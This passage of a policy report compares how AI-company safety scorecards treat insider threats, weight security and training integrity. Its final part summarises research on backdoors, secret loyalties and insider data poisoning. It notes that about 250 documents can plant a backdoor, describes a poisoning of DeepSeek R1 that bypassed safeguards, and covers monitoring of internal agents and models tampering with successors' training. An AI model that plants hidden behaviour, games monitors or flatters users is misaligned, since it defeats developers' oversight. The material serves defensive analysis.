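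Security commitments can also earn credit under other criteria. Anthropic wrote that it expected audits of its security programme to include independent validation of its threat modelling. This earned it half marks on a criterion about outside review of risk models, which is worth 2 percent of the total, and so added one point to its overall score. The scorers also cited the passage on audits under containment, as part of the evidence for Anthropic's 25 percent on proof.

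These are the results for seven of the larger companies:

| Company | Total score | Containment thresholds | Containment measures | Points that containment adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 30% | 40% | 2.3 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 5% | 40% | 1.8 |
| Meta | 21% | 38% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 63% | 25% | 2.2 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 49% | 2.6 |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 74% | 3.7 |
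| xAI | 16% | 13% | 0% | 0.2 |

Amazon led on measures because it described them at length. Its framework has nearly three pages on security, which name the encryption standards Amazon uses and explain that engineers need hardware tokens and membership of the right permission group to access model data. Amazon also uses mathematical proofs to check some of its security software. But it promised only to keep out a "malicious actor", without specifying how capable an attacker it meant, which lowered its score for thresholds.

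Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to RAND's security levels and explained why it chose each one, but it listed measures that a level "may include" without committing to them. Meta said that only "a small number of experts" would have access to its most dangerous models, but did not say how it would enforce this. OpenAI described its measures for models with "High" capability in detail but not those for the "Critical" tier above, and it set no clear standard for when security is good enough. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

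Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether commitments are present, not whether they are any good. For example, DeepMind scored 75 percent for thresholds stated in words, even though it set its security threshold for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks at SL2, a level at which RAND explicitly leaves insiders out. A company can score well on this criterion by stating clearly how much security it wants, even if it wants little.

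### Where insiders come in

None of the five containment criteria mentions insiders. The paper's glossary lists insider-threat programmes as an example of containment measures, along with network isolation, access controls and encryption. Its examples of people to keep out are state actors and cybercriminals. A scorer can credit an insider-threat programme, but a company can score well without one.

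The scorers found some insider controls in the frameworks. Anthropic named internal employees among the attackers its ASL-3 Security Standard should stop, and gave "advanced insider threat programs" as an example of containment. DeepMind's possible measures for its third security level included preventing "unilateral access", which would stop an employee from acting alone. Amazon wrote that its insider threat teams were helping to build ways to track advanced attackers who try to subvert security around AI models. The scorers cited this passage under a governance criterion on monitoring risks, on which Amazon received 25 percent.

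A reader therefore can't extract an insider-threat score from these ratings. Amazon's 74 percent for containment measures is based mainly on encryption, access controls, isolated networks and testing. Some of these measures also restrict employees, but not an engineer who already has the necessary permissions.

None of SaferAI's criteria cover unauthorised changes to training. SaferAI defines containment as preventing people from stealing a model and preventing the model from copying itself out of the company. Under separate criteria on "assurance processes", SaferAI assesses how a company would show that a model is safe even if it has dangerous capabilities. Those criteria cover a model that acts against its developers, but not whether an employee could have planted the behaviour.

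Amazon's framework includes two practices that come close to insider-threat or training-integrity controls. Amazon automatically runs proofs whenever someone changes critical security software, and rejects any change that fails them. This would hinder an engineer who wanted to weaken the encryption, but it wouldn't catch poisoned training data. Amazon also reviews training data for material that could cause unsafe behaviour, and SaferAI counted this review as a safeguard against misuse by customers. The framework's description of the review doesn't mention checking who has altered the data.

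### Anthropic's narrower promise

Anthropic's rating fell partly because it narrowed the part of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dealt with insiders. It made the change in May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the model for which it needed to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard.

The paper's account of the wording is confusing. According to its summary of Anthropic, the old standard required resistance to "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" and the new one required resistance to "sophisticated insiders" and "state-compromised insiders". Taken literally, the new standard seems to cover more people, which is hardly a retreat. But in the detailed scoring, the researchers quote Anthropic as placing the "highly sophisticated" group "out of scope for ASL-3".

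The phrases therefore probably describe whom the standard left out. On this reading, Anthropic at first excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It later excluded sophisticated insiders in general and any insider a state had compromised. This fits Stein-Perlman's description of an exception that covered many employees with access to systems that process the weights. There is a separate dispute over whether Anthropic met even the narrower standard.

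SaferAI published new ratings that July. Anthropic scored 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. TIME reported that Anthropic's score had fallen since the previous round in October 2024, partly because of the change on insiders, but did not give the earlier score. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, called the change "very bad process".

Anthropic's May 2025 policy still listed internal employees among the attackers in scope, so TIME overstated the change when it described Anthropic as having removed its commitments to tackle insider threats. An ordinary employee who tried to copy the weights could still fall under the standard.

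The change on insiders can explain only a small part of any large fall in Anthropic's score. In the later paper, the researchers criticise the change under two criteria. Anthropic scores 50 percent on the first, which covers the threshold stated in words, and 10 percent on the second, which covers whether a company has justified its thresholds by modelling the risks. If the older wording had raised each score by one step on SaferAI's scale, Anthropic's total would have been about 0.7 points higher. The July round also used 65 criteria, so the effect was probably similar then.

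SaferAI also objected that the policy's procedure for responding to incidents was less detailed than in the first version, from 2023, and that the policy no longer mentioned planning for a pause in scaling.

SaferAI had also changed its method. In 2024 it assessed everything a company had published, including research papers and the documents released with new models. By July 2025 it assessed only the frameworks, against more detailed criteria. A company's score could therefore fall between the two rounds without any change in what it did or promised, although Semafor described the rounds as the same analysis.

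Anthropic published research in 2022 on open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Stelling and colleagues say they wouldn't know whether to credit such a paper, since the company may have dropped the practice. The criteria on finding unknown risks are worth 5 percent of the total, and Anthropic scored zero on them. Deciding which documents count can therefore affect a rating much more than a clause about insiders can.

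Google DeepMind's score also fell between the two rounds. Like Anthropic, it publishes a lot of safety research, so the narrower scope may have lowered both companies' scores. DeepMind had also weakened its framework, for instance by dropping a fixed schedule for testing its models. Meta's score rose from 14 to 22 percent, and xAI's rose from 0 to 18 percent.

The effect on Anthropic's score may have been small, but the criticism of Anthropic's timing is serious. A company sets a security standard in advance so that it can't adjust the standard when a valuable product is ready for release. SaferAI wanted Anthropic to justify any relaxation with risk modelling done before it developed the model, and to explain why its earlier assessment had overestimated the risks.

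In Anthropic's defence, the narrower wording described its security more accurately if, as Stein-Perlman presumed, it could not stop sophisticated insiders. Leaving the old promise in the framework and quietly breaking it would have protected Anthropic's rating, because SaferAI rates frameworks as written and can't penalise a company for failing to follow its own.

### Why the best practices add up to 54 percent

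To see how much better companies could do, Stelling and colleagues took the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combined these scores using the usual weights. A company that made all of these commitments would score 54 percent, three times the median and 20 points more than Anthropic.

| Dimension | Median | Best scores combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
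| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The researchers conclude that many low scores may reflect what companies have chosen to adopt rather than what is feasible. Their case is strongest for governance, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors that an AI company could copy. Risk analysis may need methods that don't exist yet, which would explain why even the best scores there are low.

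Security is closer to governance in this respect, because companies can borrow established practices. The highest score for containment measures was Amazon's 74 percent, compared with 40 percent for safeguards against misuse. On the five containment criteria, the imaginary company would earn about 4.4 of the 6.1 available points. It would get most of them by describing its security as fully as Amazon did, which would not require adding any controls against insiders.

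The 54 percent figure also assumes that a commitment that suits one company would suit another. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the researchers regard as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The other companies may have good ideas for the leaders to copy, or, as the researchers suggest, they may find it easier to write ambitious policies because they face less pressure to carry them out.

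G42, which scored 90 percent for the containment thresholds it sets in words, is one of these companies. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework. Advice from a test's designers should make the test easier to pass, though this doesn't invalidate the score.

### Grading a promise and grading a practice

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the July 2025 ratings didn't take all of the company's safety efforts into account and that its approach "extends well beyond what's captured". The comment also applied to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which appeared on the same day.

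This objection describes SaferAI's method correctly, and it is particularly strong for security, where companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Amazon and Google both run large cloud businesses, yet Amazon scored 74 percent for containment measures and DeepMind 25 percent. Amazon's security is unlikely to be three times as good. The scores more likely differ because Amazon wrote three pages about its measures while DeepMind listed possibilities.

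In the same TIME article, Campos said that Google scored low despite doing some good safety research because it made few solid commitments. He also called the company's release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure". This criticism is about Google's conduct, and under the paper's rules such a failure wouldn't affect its score.

Stelling and colleagues argue for assessing only the frameworks because a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a research paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned. Counting everything a company publishes would also favour large companies that publish more. The researchers accept that their approach may underrate a company with strong security and a short framework, but they argue that companies should document their practices publicly.

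SaferAI marks down frameworks for vague phrases such as "may include", which a regulator would struggle to enforce. This wording matters because a California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

But a good score for promises is weak evidence of good security. xAI had committed in its framework to share its test results, yet it released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document. SaferAI also gives credit for measures that a company only plans, whereas the White House scorers gave Meta no credit for its stated intention on insider threats.

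Companies can also withdraw promises. In August, xAI replaced its February 2025 framework with a version that often used "may" where the earlier one had "would". Its total in the paper is 16 percent, two points below its July score. The paper's scores for Anthropic are for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026 with a third version that dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change, which the researchers contrast with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

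## The FLI AI Safety Index and its expert panel

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) borrows SaferAI's criteria for one part of its AI Safety Index, but it leaves the scoring to a panel of outside experts, who look at what companies do as well as what they promise. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What the reviewers judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders |
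| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmark results, privacy, serious incidents and military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published policies on severe risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, and positions on regulation |

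None of the six domains in the Future of Life Institute's index is devoted to how well companies secure their own systems, although the index's web page describes them as "key safety and security domains".

### From evidence to a grade

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. On 20 April they also emailed the companies a survey, which has 35 questions according to the method section and 34 according to the survey's introduction. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered the previous survey.

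Staff sorted the evidence into sheets that summarise each company's position on every indicator. On 3 June they sent the sheets and survey answers to seven reviewers. The panel includes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. None of the seven published biographies mentions work on information security.

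Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave each company one letter grade per domain, guided by a written scale. In Safety Frameworks, for example, a B means a robust framework with minor gaps, and an F means no credible framework. Reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain freely, because the Future of Life Institute wanted them to emphasise what they considered most critical. The institute acknowledges a tension between this freedom and consistency across the panel.

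Each letter grade corresponds to a number, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. A company's score for a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. If three reviewers gave a company a B and two Cs in a domain, its score there would be 2.33. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between a B and a D.

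### The grades

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety Frameworks | Governance and Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
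| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute's scorecard gives OpenAI a C overall, but the accompanying text gives it a C+. The C is probably correct. All the other overall grades fit a rule of rounding down to the nearest grade boundary, and a C+ starts at 2.3. The scorecard also marks OpenAI as having fallen from the C+ it received in December 2025.

The Safety Frameworks grades show how much discretion the reviewers had. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received a D-, although their lack of a published framework would seem to call for an F, partly because reviewers credited them for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek signed the same Chinese industry commitments as those two companies and got an F. Anthropic came first because reviewers considered its framework the most detailed, although one reviewer thought the company's retreat from earlier commitments had undermined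 safety frameworks across the industry.

### Where insiders appear in the evidence

Security belongs mainly to an indicator called Risk Treatment, one of the four in Safety Frameworks. It covers containment (controlling access to models), safeguards against misuse and accidents, evidence that a model is safe, and continuous monitoring. These are the parts of each company's entry that come closest to security:

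| Company | Closest material in the Risk Treatment entry |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keeping or improving its existing ASL-3 protections, and exploring new security methods |
| OpenAI | Safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models, with no account of how it protects weights |
| Google DeepMind | A RAND-based security level for each critical level of capability |
| Meta | Identity controls, rate limits and logging to prevent misuse of its models |
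| xAI | Safety training, instructions to the model and filters, with nothing on security |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | A shared commitment to detect data poisoning, encrypt operational data and control access |
| Mistral | An international commitment to robust security controls for unreleased weights |

None of these entries mentions employees. The last two rows describe commitments the companies signed rather than their own policies, and the Future of Life Institute included them only for reference.

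Insider threats appear elsewhere on the same sheet, in a column that summarises the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop and adopt suitable measures, including measures against insider threats. But the institute supplied these rules as background, not as a grading standard, and the companies' entries contained almost nothing that a reviewer could have compared with them.

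The summaries also leave out relevant details. DeepMind's entry mentions "SL2+" but not that this level adds measures against insiders. Reviewers could follow the links to the original documents, but those who relied on the summary would have missed one of the few recent improvements in this area.

The most direct evidence on insiders is in a different domain, Existential Safety, under an indicator about controlling misaligned AI inside companies. Anthropic says there that it aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by human insiders or AI systems, and training data or processes that conflict with its published principles for its models. Such a system could catch both theft and sabotage. It is still a goal, tied to the point at which AI can automate research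 in key areas.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic presents stricter controls only as recommendations for the whole industry. These controls include dividing the company into compartments, enforcing rules on AI use for all staff "up to and including the CEO", and preventing unauthorised changes to models. A reviewer could credit Anthropic for its logging plan or mark it down for not committing to the stricter controls, but either judgement would affect the company's Existential Safety grade, not the grade for its framework.

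OpenAI's entry under the same indicator describes a system that reads the full record of what the company's internal coding agents do, including their written reasoning, and raises an alert if their actions may break security policy. OpenAI also lists an uneditable database of agents' actions as a possible safeguard. These measures could expose an employee who used an agent to steal or sabotage a model, but wouldn't catch an employee who did so without one.

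The index describes two incidents at xAI under Information Sharing. In February and May 2025, someone made unauthorised changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape how xAI's chatbot Grok behaves. The first change led to political censorship and the second to racially charged statements. Changing the prompt requires access to xAI's systems, so these were probably insider incidents. xAI responded by publishing its prompts, and the institute reports the episode under an indicator on which companies earn credit for this kind of openness. Publishing prompts lets outsiders spot suspicious ones, but it doesn't stop an employee from changing them.

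### DeepMind's security levels

DeepMind's Risk Treatment entry is the most specific about security. Its framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm, and recommends a level of security for each:

| Critical capability | Recommended security |
|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ |
| Help with cyberattacks | SL2+ |
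| Harmful manipulation | SL2+ |
| Accelerating AI research | SL3 |
| Automating AI research | SL4 |

DeepMind adopts RAND's security goals and principles "rather than the benchmarks (i.e. concrete measures)". SL3 in this framework therefore means trying to withstand the attackers RAND put at SL3, including disgruntled employees. DeepMind doesn't commit to using the specific controls RAND listed for doing so.

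There is a reasonable case for this approach, since RAND did not consider its lists a complete standard and a company with Google's infrastructure may have better ways to reach the same goal. But the approach makes the commitment harder to check. An inspector could count the people who can copy a weight file, but would struggle to establish whether a company can withstand a determined spy. The Future of Life Institute also found no internal or external audit function in DeepMind's framework.

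In its summary of the panel's views, the institute credits DeepMind with "sound RAND-based security-level mapping". This is the only comment in the published Safety Frameworks findings on how companies secure their own models. The praise is fair for the structure of the mapping, which SaferAI also rated highly.

The mapping looks weaker for insider threats. The "plus" in SL2+ adds some protection against insiders, but DeepMind's framework doesn't recommend SL3 until a model can accelerate AI research.

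### What the institute says it cannot assess

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess practices such as "cybersecurity investments to protect model weights", because companies rarely disclose them. It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is a poor substitute, because a company could thoroughly test whether its model can carry out cyberattacks and still let any engineer take a copy of the model.

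The institute chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies. This avoids guesswork in grading, but it also means the index can omit a subject because no company publishes anything about it. In the White House scoring, by contrast, a company that published nothing about insider threats lost a point.

The institute also cannot verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that official reports are true. It calls this "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". The assumption is in tension with one of the edition's main findings, that the behaviour of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI makes stated commitments an unreliable guide to actual safety practice.

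### What companies said in the survey

The survey let the institute ask about things companies don't normally publish. Because the institute planned to publish every answer in full and told companies to leave out confidential information, it could not expect details of their defences. It could still have asked whether a company has an insider-risk programme, but the survey has no questions about that, staff screening or who can copy the weights.

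One question comes fairly close, covering which safeguards a company requires when many of its own teams use a frontier model. One option is to restrict "helpful-only" models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, to staff who apply for temporary access with a legitimate research need. This would limit what a malicious employee could do with the model and how many people could leak the helpful-only version.

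No company ticks that option in the published answers:

- **Z.ai** ticked four others. It said that it applies safeguards against misuse, keeps records of all internal use for at least 30 days, analyses them for abnormal activity, and monitors suspicious outputs live.
- **OpenAI** referred to its answer about monitoring coding agents.
- **Anthropic**, as quoted in the evidence sheets, said it had a "nuanced rigorous approach to safeguards" that depended on the product, the type of harm and the use.

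Z.ai's answer is the clearest of the three, although the company received a D- overall. Its logs cover what people ask a model and how it responds. They would help catch an employee who misused the model, but not necessarily one who copied the weight file or edited the training data, because neither requires prompting the model. An outsider can check almost nothing in Anthropic's answer.

FLI also asked companies whether the model they released was the same version that went through its final safety tests. This matters because a test gives little information about changes made afterwards. Z.ai, Anthropic and Meta said they had released the same version. DeepMind said it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing.

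DeepMind chose the option for companies that had described all such changes in the model's documentation, but added that the summary for 3.1 Pro didn't mention them. It pointed to a fuller report on the earlier 3.0 Pro, which it considered its last new flagship model under its framework. For 3.1 Pro, the model in question, the option for undescribed changes seems more accurate.

The published table also mistakenly repeats DeepMind's answer word for word in OpenAI's column, including its references to 3.1 Pro and to DeepMind's own framework. The table therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI released the version it had tested. The Future of Life Institute sent the survey results to the reviewers, but it is unclear whether their copy had the same mistake.

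Even a correct answer would have limited value against sabotage, because the question covers only changes the company knows about. If an engineer had secretly altered the model before the final tests, the company could truthfully say that it released the version it tested.

The survey also asks how much access outside testers had before release. The highest level it lists is being able to read and change a model's weights or internal activity, which would help testers look for hidden behaviour. OpenAI and Meta said they had provided helpful-only or base versions, and DeepMind said it had provided a version without some of its filters. None of the three reported giving testers access to the weights.

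A question about emergencies covers what a company could do after discovering that someone had tampered with a model. One option is to roll back to an earlier version, which helps only if that version has not been tampered with. Z.ai said that within the past year it had successfully tested a full rollback, including for internal use. OpenAI said it could roll back a model worldwide and had done so in 2025, when an update made one of its models overly flattering.

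The companies also reported how far they had implemented their frameworks. DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI said its implementation was still in progress. These answers are hard to compare because the frameworks require different things. For example, DeepMind only recommends its security levels, so it can claim full implementation more easily than a company that has promised specific controls.

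OpenAI used the survey's final comment box to describe its bug bounty programme, its policy for handling reports of security flaws, and its grants for research on protecting AI systems. It also cited a longer document on its security measures. The programmes it described bring in outside help but do little to guard against a dishonest employee.

### Whistleblowing when the suspect is senior

Many insider controls depend on someone in authority acting on a warning. This can fail if the suspect is an executive, who may be able to approve an exception, block an investigation or fire whoever gave the warning. Staff then need a way to reach the board or an outside authority without going through the suspect. RAND includes instructions for this at SL4.

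Three of the four Governance and Accountability indicators cover whistleblowing. One is about how much of its policy a company publishes, one about the quality of the policy, and one about how the company has treated people who raised concerns. For the quality indicator, the Future of Life Institute's staff scored 29 items from 0 to 10, based on international standards and on concerns specific to AI. A company got 0 for any item on which they had no information. Several items bear directly on a senior suspect:

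| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channel for reports about senior executives or board members | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Fully anonymous reporting that allows two-way contact | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear information about reporting outside the company | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Protection for reporting poor risk management or cybersecurity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Independent investigators with enough expertise and resources | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
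| Monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Overall average for the policy** | **5.7** | **5.4** | **5.6** | **4.7** |

None of the other five companies averaged more than 1.0. The four in the table have similar averages, but their policies would work quite differently for an employee who suspected the chief executive. OpenAI and Google would provide a separate channel for the report, while Anthropic would let the employee stay anonymous when answering the investigators' questions.

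Anthropic's zero for having a separate channel for reports about executives is surprising. According to the institute's own sheet on frameworks, reports about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, go to at least one board member. Perhaps the scorers gave no credit because this route covers only one executive.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also said in the survey that their whistleblowing teams can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. That independence would be valuable if the claims are accurate, but the institute cannot test them.

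The indicator on past treatment of staff provides a partial check on whether companies follow their policies, and the panel found that several had not. Meta, for example, scored 8 out of 10 for its provisions on AI safety, but it obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that exposes a former director to a $50,000 fine each time she breaks a non-disparagement agreement. An employee deciding whether to report an executive may give more weight to that case than to the policy.

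Whistleblowing helps only if someone notices the misconduct. If an executive asks three engineers to bypass a security check, any of them could report it, but there may be no witnesses when an engineer quietly adds a few poisoned examples to a training set.

### How much security can change the overall grade

AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) summarised the edition by reporting that Anthropic ranked first and that the industry worldwide was failing to combat "existential" threats. Readers of such coverage see overall results, in which security plays a very small part.

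If reviewers had given equal weight to every indicator within a domain, Risk Treatment would make up a quarter of Safety Frameworks, which is a sixth of the overall score. Risk Treatment would therefore count for one twenty-fourth of the total, or about 4 percent. A company that improved its Risk Treatment by two full grades, from a D to a B, would raise its overall score by 2 ÷ 24, or about 0.08 points.

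That gain would not change the order of the top four companies, which are at least 0.27 points apart, but it could change some letter grades. OpenAI needs 0.02 more points for a C+, and Anthropic needs 0.04 more for a B-.

Insider controls are only part of containment, which is only part of the Risk Treatment indicator. If containment made up a third of that indicator, improving it by two grades would add less than 0.03 points to the overall score. The three whistleblowing indicators would together make up an eighth of the overall score, three times the share of Risk Treatment.

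This arithmetic is only an illustration, because the reviewers chose their own weights. A reviewer who considered insider threats the most important part of a framework could have based the whole Safety Frameworks grade on them. If every reviewer had done so, a two-grade improvement would have added a third of a point. But the published findings for that domain don't mention insiders, and the evidence sheets contained little about them for the reviewers to grade.

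The Future of Life Institute also lists ways for each company to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". It tells Anthropic to restore its commitments to pause development, OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's safety advisers, and Meta to strengthen its protection of whistleblowers. The list does not include better model-weight security or an insider-risk programme for any of the nine companies.

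## Whether any scorecard measures training integrity

None of the four scorecards gives a headline score for training integrity, the assurance that nobody has secretly changed a model or what went into it. The closest individual criteria mostly cover theft or AI systems that misbehave.

### Sabotage and subversion

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides attacks on a model into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model worse, for example less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion makes it serve a hidden purpose that the attacker chose.

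Developers should notice most sabotage fairly easily, because their routine performance tests will show that the model has got worse. Subversion can be much harder to find, depending on the form it takes:

- **Systematic bias:** the model consistently favours one side, such as the Chinese Communist Party. Evaluators can detect this by asking it many political questions.
- **Backdoor:** the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does something harmful. Tests that don't include the trigger will probably miss it.
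- **Secret loyalty:** the model works towards the attacker's goals in many different situations, without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time weren't capable enough for this but that models might be in the near future.

Protecting weights from theft does not prevent sabotage or subversion, because an attacker can change a model without obtaining a copy. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, which DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safeguards. The attack required no access to DeepSeek's systems, and DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights, so no one needed to steal them.

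Insiders have a better chance than outsiders of poisoning a model's training data. Companies use mostly private data in the later stages of training, when they shape how a model responds, so poisoning that data usually takes inside access. An insider can also study the company's data filters and write examples that will pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check their private data less strictly than text from the internet, where they expect attacks.

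Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne apply this result to a much larger model trained on 100 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), assuming that 250 documents would still be enough. Those documents contain about 287,000 tokens. If a filter caught 99.9 percent of poisoned text, an outsider would need to supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only about 0.0003 percent of the training data. An insider who could add documents after filtering would need only the original 250.

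Theft protection helps a little, because an engineer who can't log in to the training systems can neither copy nor alter the model. But many engineers need that access to do their jobs.

### What a grader would need to ask

Banerjee and Aarne recommend four lines of defence: securing the systems used for training, auditing the data, auditing the finished model, and "AI control", which means monitoring and restricting a model in use in case someone has compromised it. A grader who wanted to cover the first three could ask each company:

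- Who can change the training data, code, data filters or reward settings, and can anyone do so alone?
- Can the company trace its training data to the source and list every later change?
- Does it record these changes in a form that staff can't edit?
- Has anyone outside the training team searched the finished model for hidden behaviour?
- Can it show that the model its customers use is the one those people examined?

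The last question matters because an attacker could train a poisoned copy separately and swap it for the real model. Comparing fingerprints would reveal the swap.

Checking the training itself is harder. Banerjee and Aarne suggest making training runs exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun one and compare the results. Another option is to save the model, its data and its settings at every step, but this would take an enormous amount of storage. They say both ideas need more research, so a grader couldn't yet reasonably expect a company to do either.

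The questions also have to cover people at every level, from executives who can override controls to junior engineers, who have less authority but work directly with the data and attract less attention.

Graders have no common scale for answers about training integrity. They can use RAND's security levels to grade protection against theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity. They propose that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards with integrity protections at SL3, SL4 and SL5, so that even SL3 would cover insiders.

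### What the four scorecards cover

The table below shows how the scorecards treat the seven controls from the start of the report. "Scored" means a criterion gives credit for the control. "Mentioned" means the control, or something close to it, appears in the evidence or background material for the grades. "Absent" means no criterion covers the control. "Open" means a broad criterion or category neither names the control nor rules out credit for it.

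| Control | White House scoring | AI Lab Watch | SaferAI | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff screening | Absent: not among the 30 indicators | Open: security category | Open: containment measures | Open: Risk Treatment |
| Insider-risk programme | Scored: "Insider threat detection program" | Open: security category | Mentioned: Anthropic's programmes, under containment | Mentioned: EU rules, given as background |
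| Limits on access to weights | Scored: "Limiting weight-level access to relevant personnel" | Open: security category | Scored: containment measures | Scored: containment, within Risk Treatment |
| Two-person approval of changes to training | Mentioned: Anthropic's two-party controls, under weight security | Open: security category, which includes code | Absent: containment covers access to models, not changes to training | Mentioned: Anthropic's advice to the industry on unauthorised changes |
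| Data provenance | Absent: the "provenance" indicators cover AI-generated media | Open: no category description mentions training data | Absent: Amazon's data review counts as a safeguard against misuse | Mentioned: three Chinese companies' commitment to detect data poisoning |
| Tamper-evident logs | Mentioned: Microsoft's access logs, under access limits | Open: security category | Open: containment measures | Mentioned: OpenAI's possible uneditable record of agents' actions |
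| Independent checks of the finished model | Absent: "External red-teaming" doesn't require a search for hidden behaviour | Open: risk assessment category | Absent: assurance criteria don't cover planted behaviour | Open: outside tests look for dangerous capabilities |

Three scorecards credit limits on access to weights, which guard against theft. None clearly credits any of the last four controls, which are the ones that would prevent or reveal tampering. AI Lab Watch is the least certain case, because Stein-Perlman describes his categories in a sentence or two without naming individual controls.

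The White House scoring shows how a focus on weights can leave out training. Inflection restricted access to its data and code, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point for access limits because their criterion explicitly excludes data and code. This is a fair reading of the pledge, which is about weights. But an insider trying to subvert a model would most likely change its data or code, so limits on access to those are more relevant to training integrity than limits on access to weights.

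Anthropic earned its point for weight security partly through two-party controls and "supply chain levels for software artifacts", a scheme that helps show that nobody has tampered with software between its source code and the finished product. These are integrity controls, but Anthropic got credit for using them to protect weights. The score doesn't indicate whether they also covered training data.

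The commitment on watermarking and provenance concerns labels that identify audio and images as AI-generated. It doesn't cover where training data came from, though the word "provenance" could suggest that it does. Its average score is the highest of the eight commitments, at 92.2 percent, but many companies received full marks only because they don't make models that produce audio or images.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual ranking whose 2025 edition came out that December, comes closer. Wang and colleagues, who based their method on its first edition, describe it as 100 indicators that cover a model's properties, its use, and the resources used to build it, such as data and computing power. Since the index measures transparency, a company can improve its position by disclosing more about its data. Data provenance involves knowing where the data came from and who has changed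 it since, and disclosure could help with the first of these. But a company could list all its sources accurately without realising that an engineer had later added 250 documents.

### Criteria that come close

AI Lab Watch's scheming category and the AI Safety Index's indicator on controlling misaligned AI both concern models that misbehave while a company uses them internally. They cover faults in the AI, not whether a person changed it. A company that caught its model inserting flaws into code would still have to find out whether the behaviour had emerged by accident or an employee had trained it in.

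These criteria are still partly relevant, because monitoring can block a harmful action whatever its cause. Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned models among their four main threats, since companies want to use AI to automate AI research, and a misaligned model could then tamper with the training of its successor. Approval rules for training therefore need to cover changes made by AI agents as well as by staff.

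Publishing a model's intended behaviour is another partial measure. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude models. Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with these documents. If a chatbot kept praising one politician despite a published promise of even-handedness, users could point out the contradiction. But the documents don't show that companies followed them in training, and a model with a backdoor could comply in every test that lacked the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne want future standards to include a way for companies to prove that they trained a model on a particular specification.

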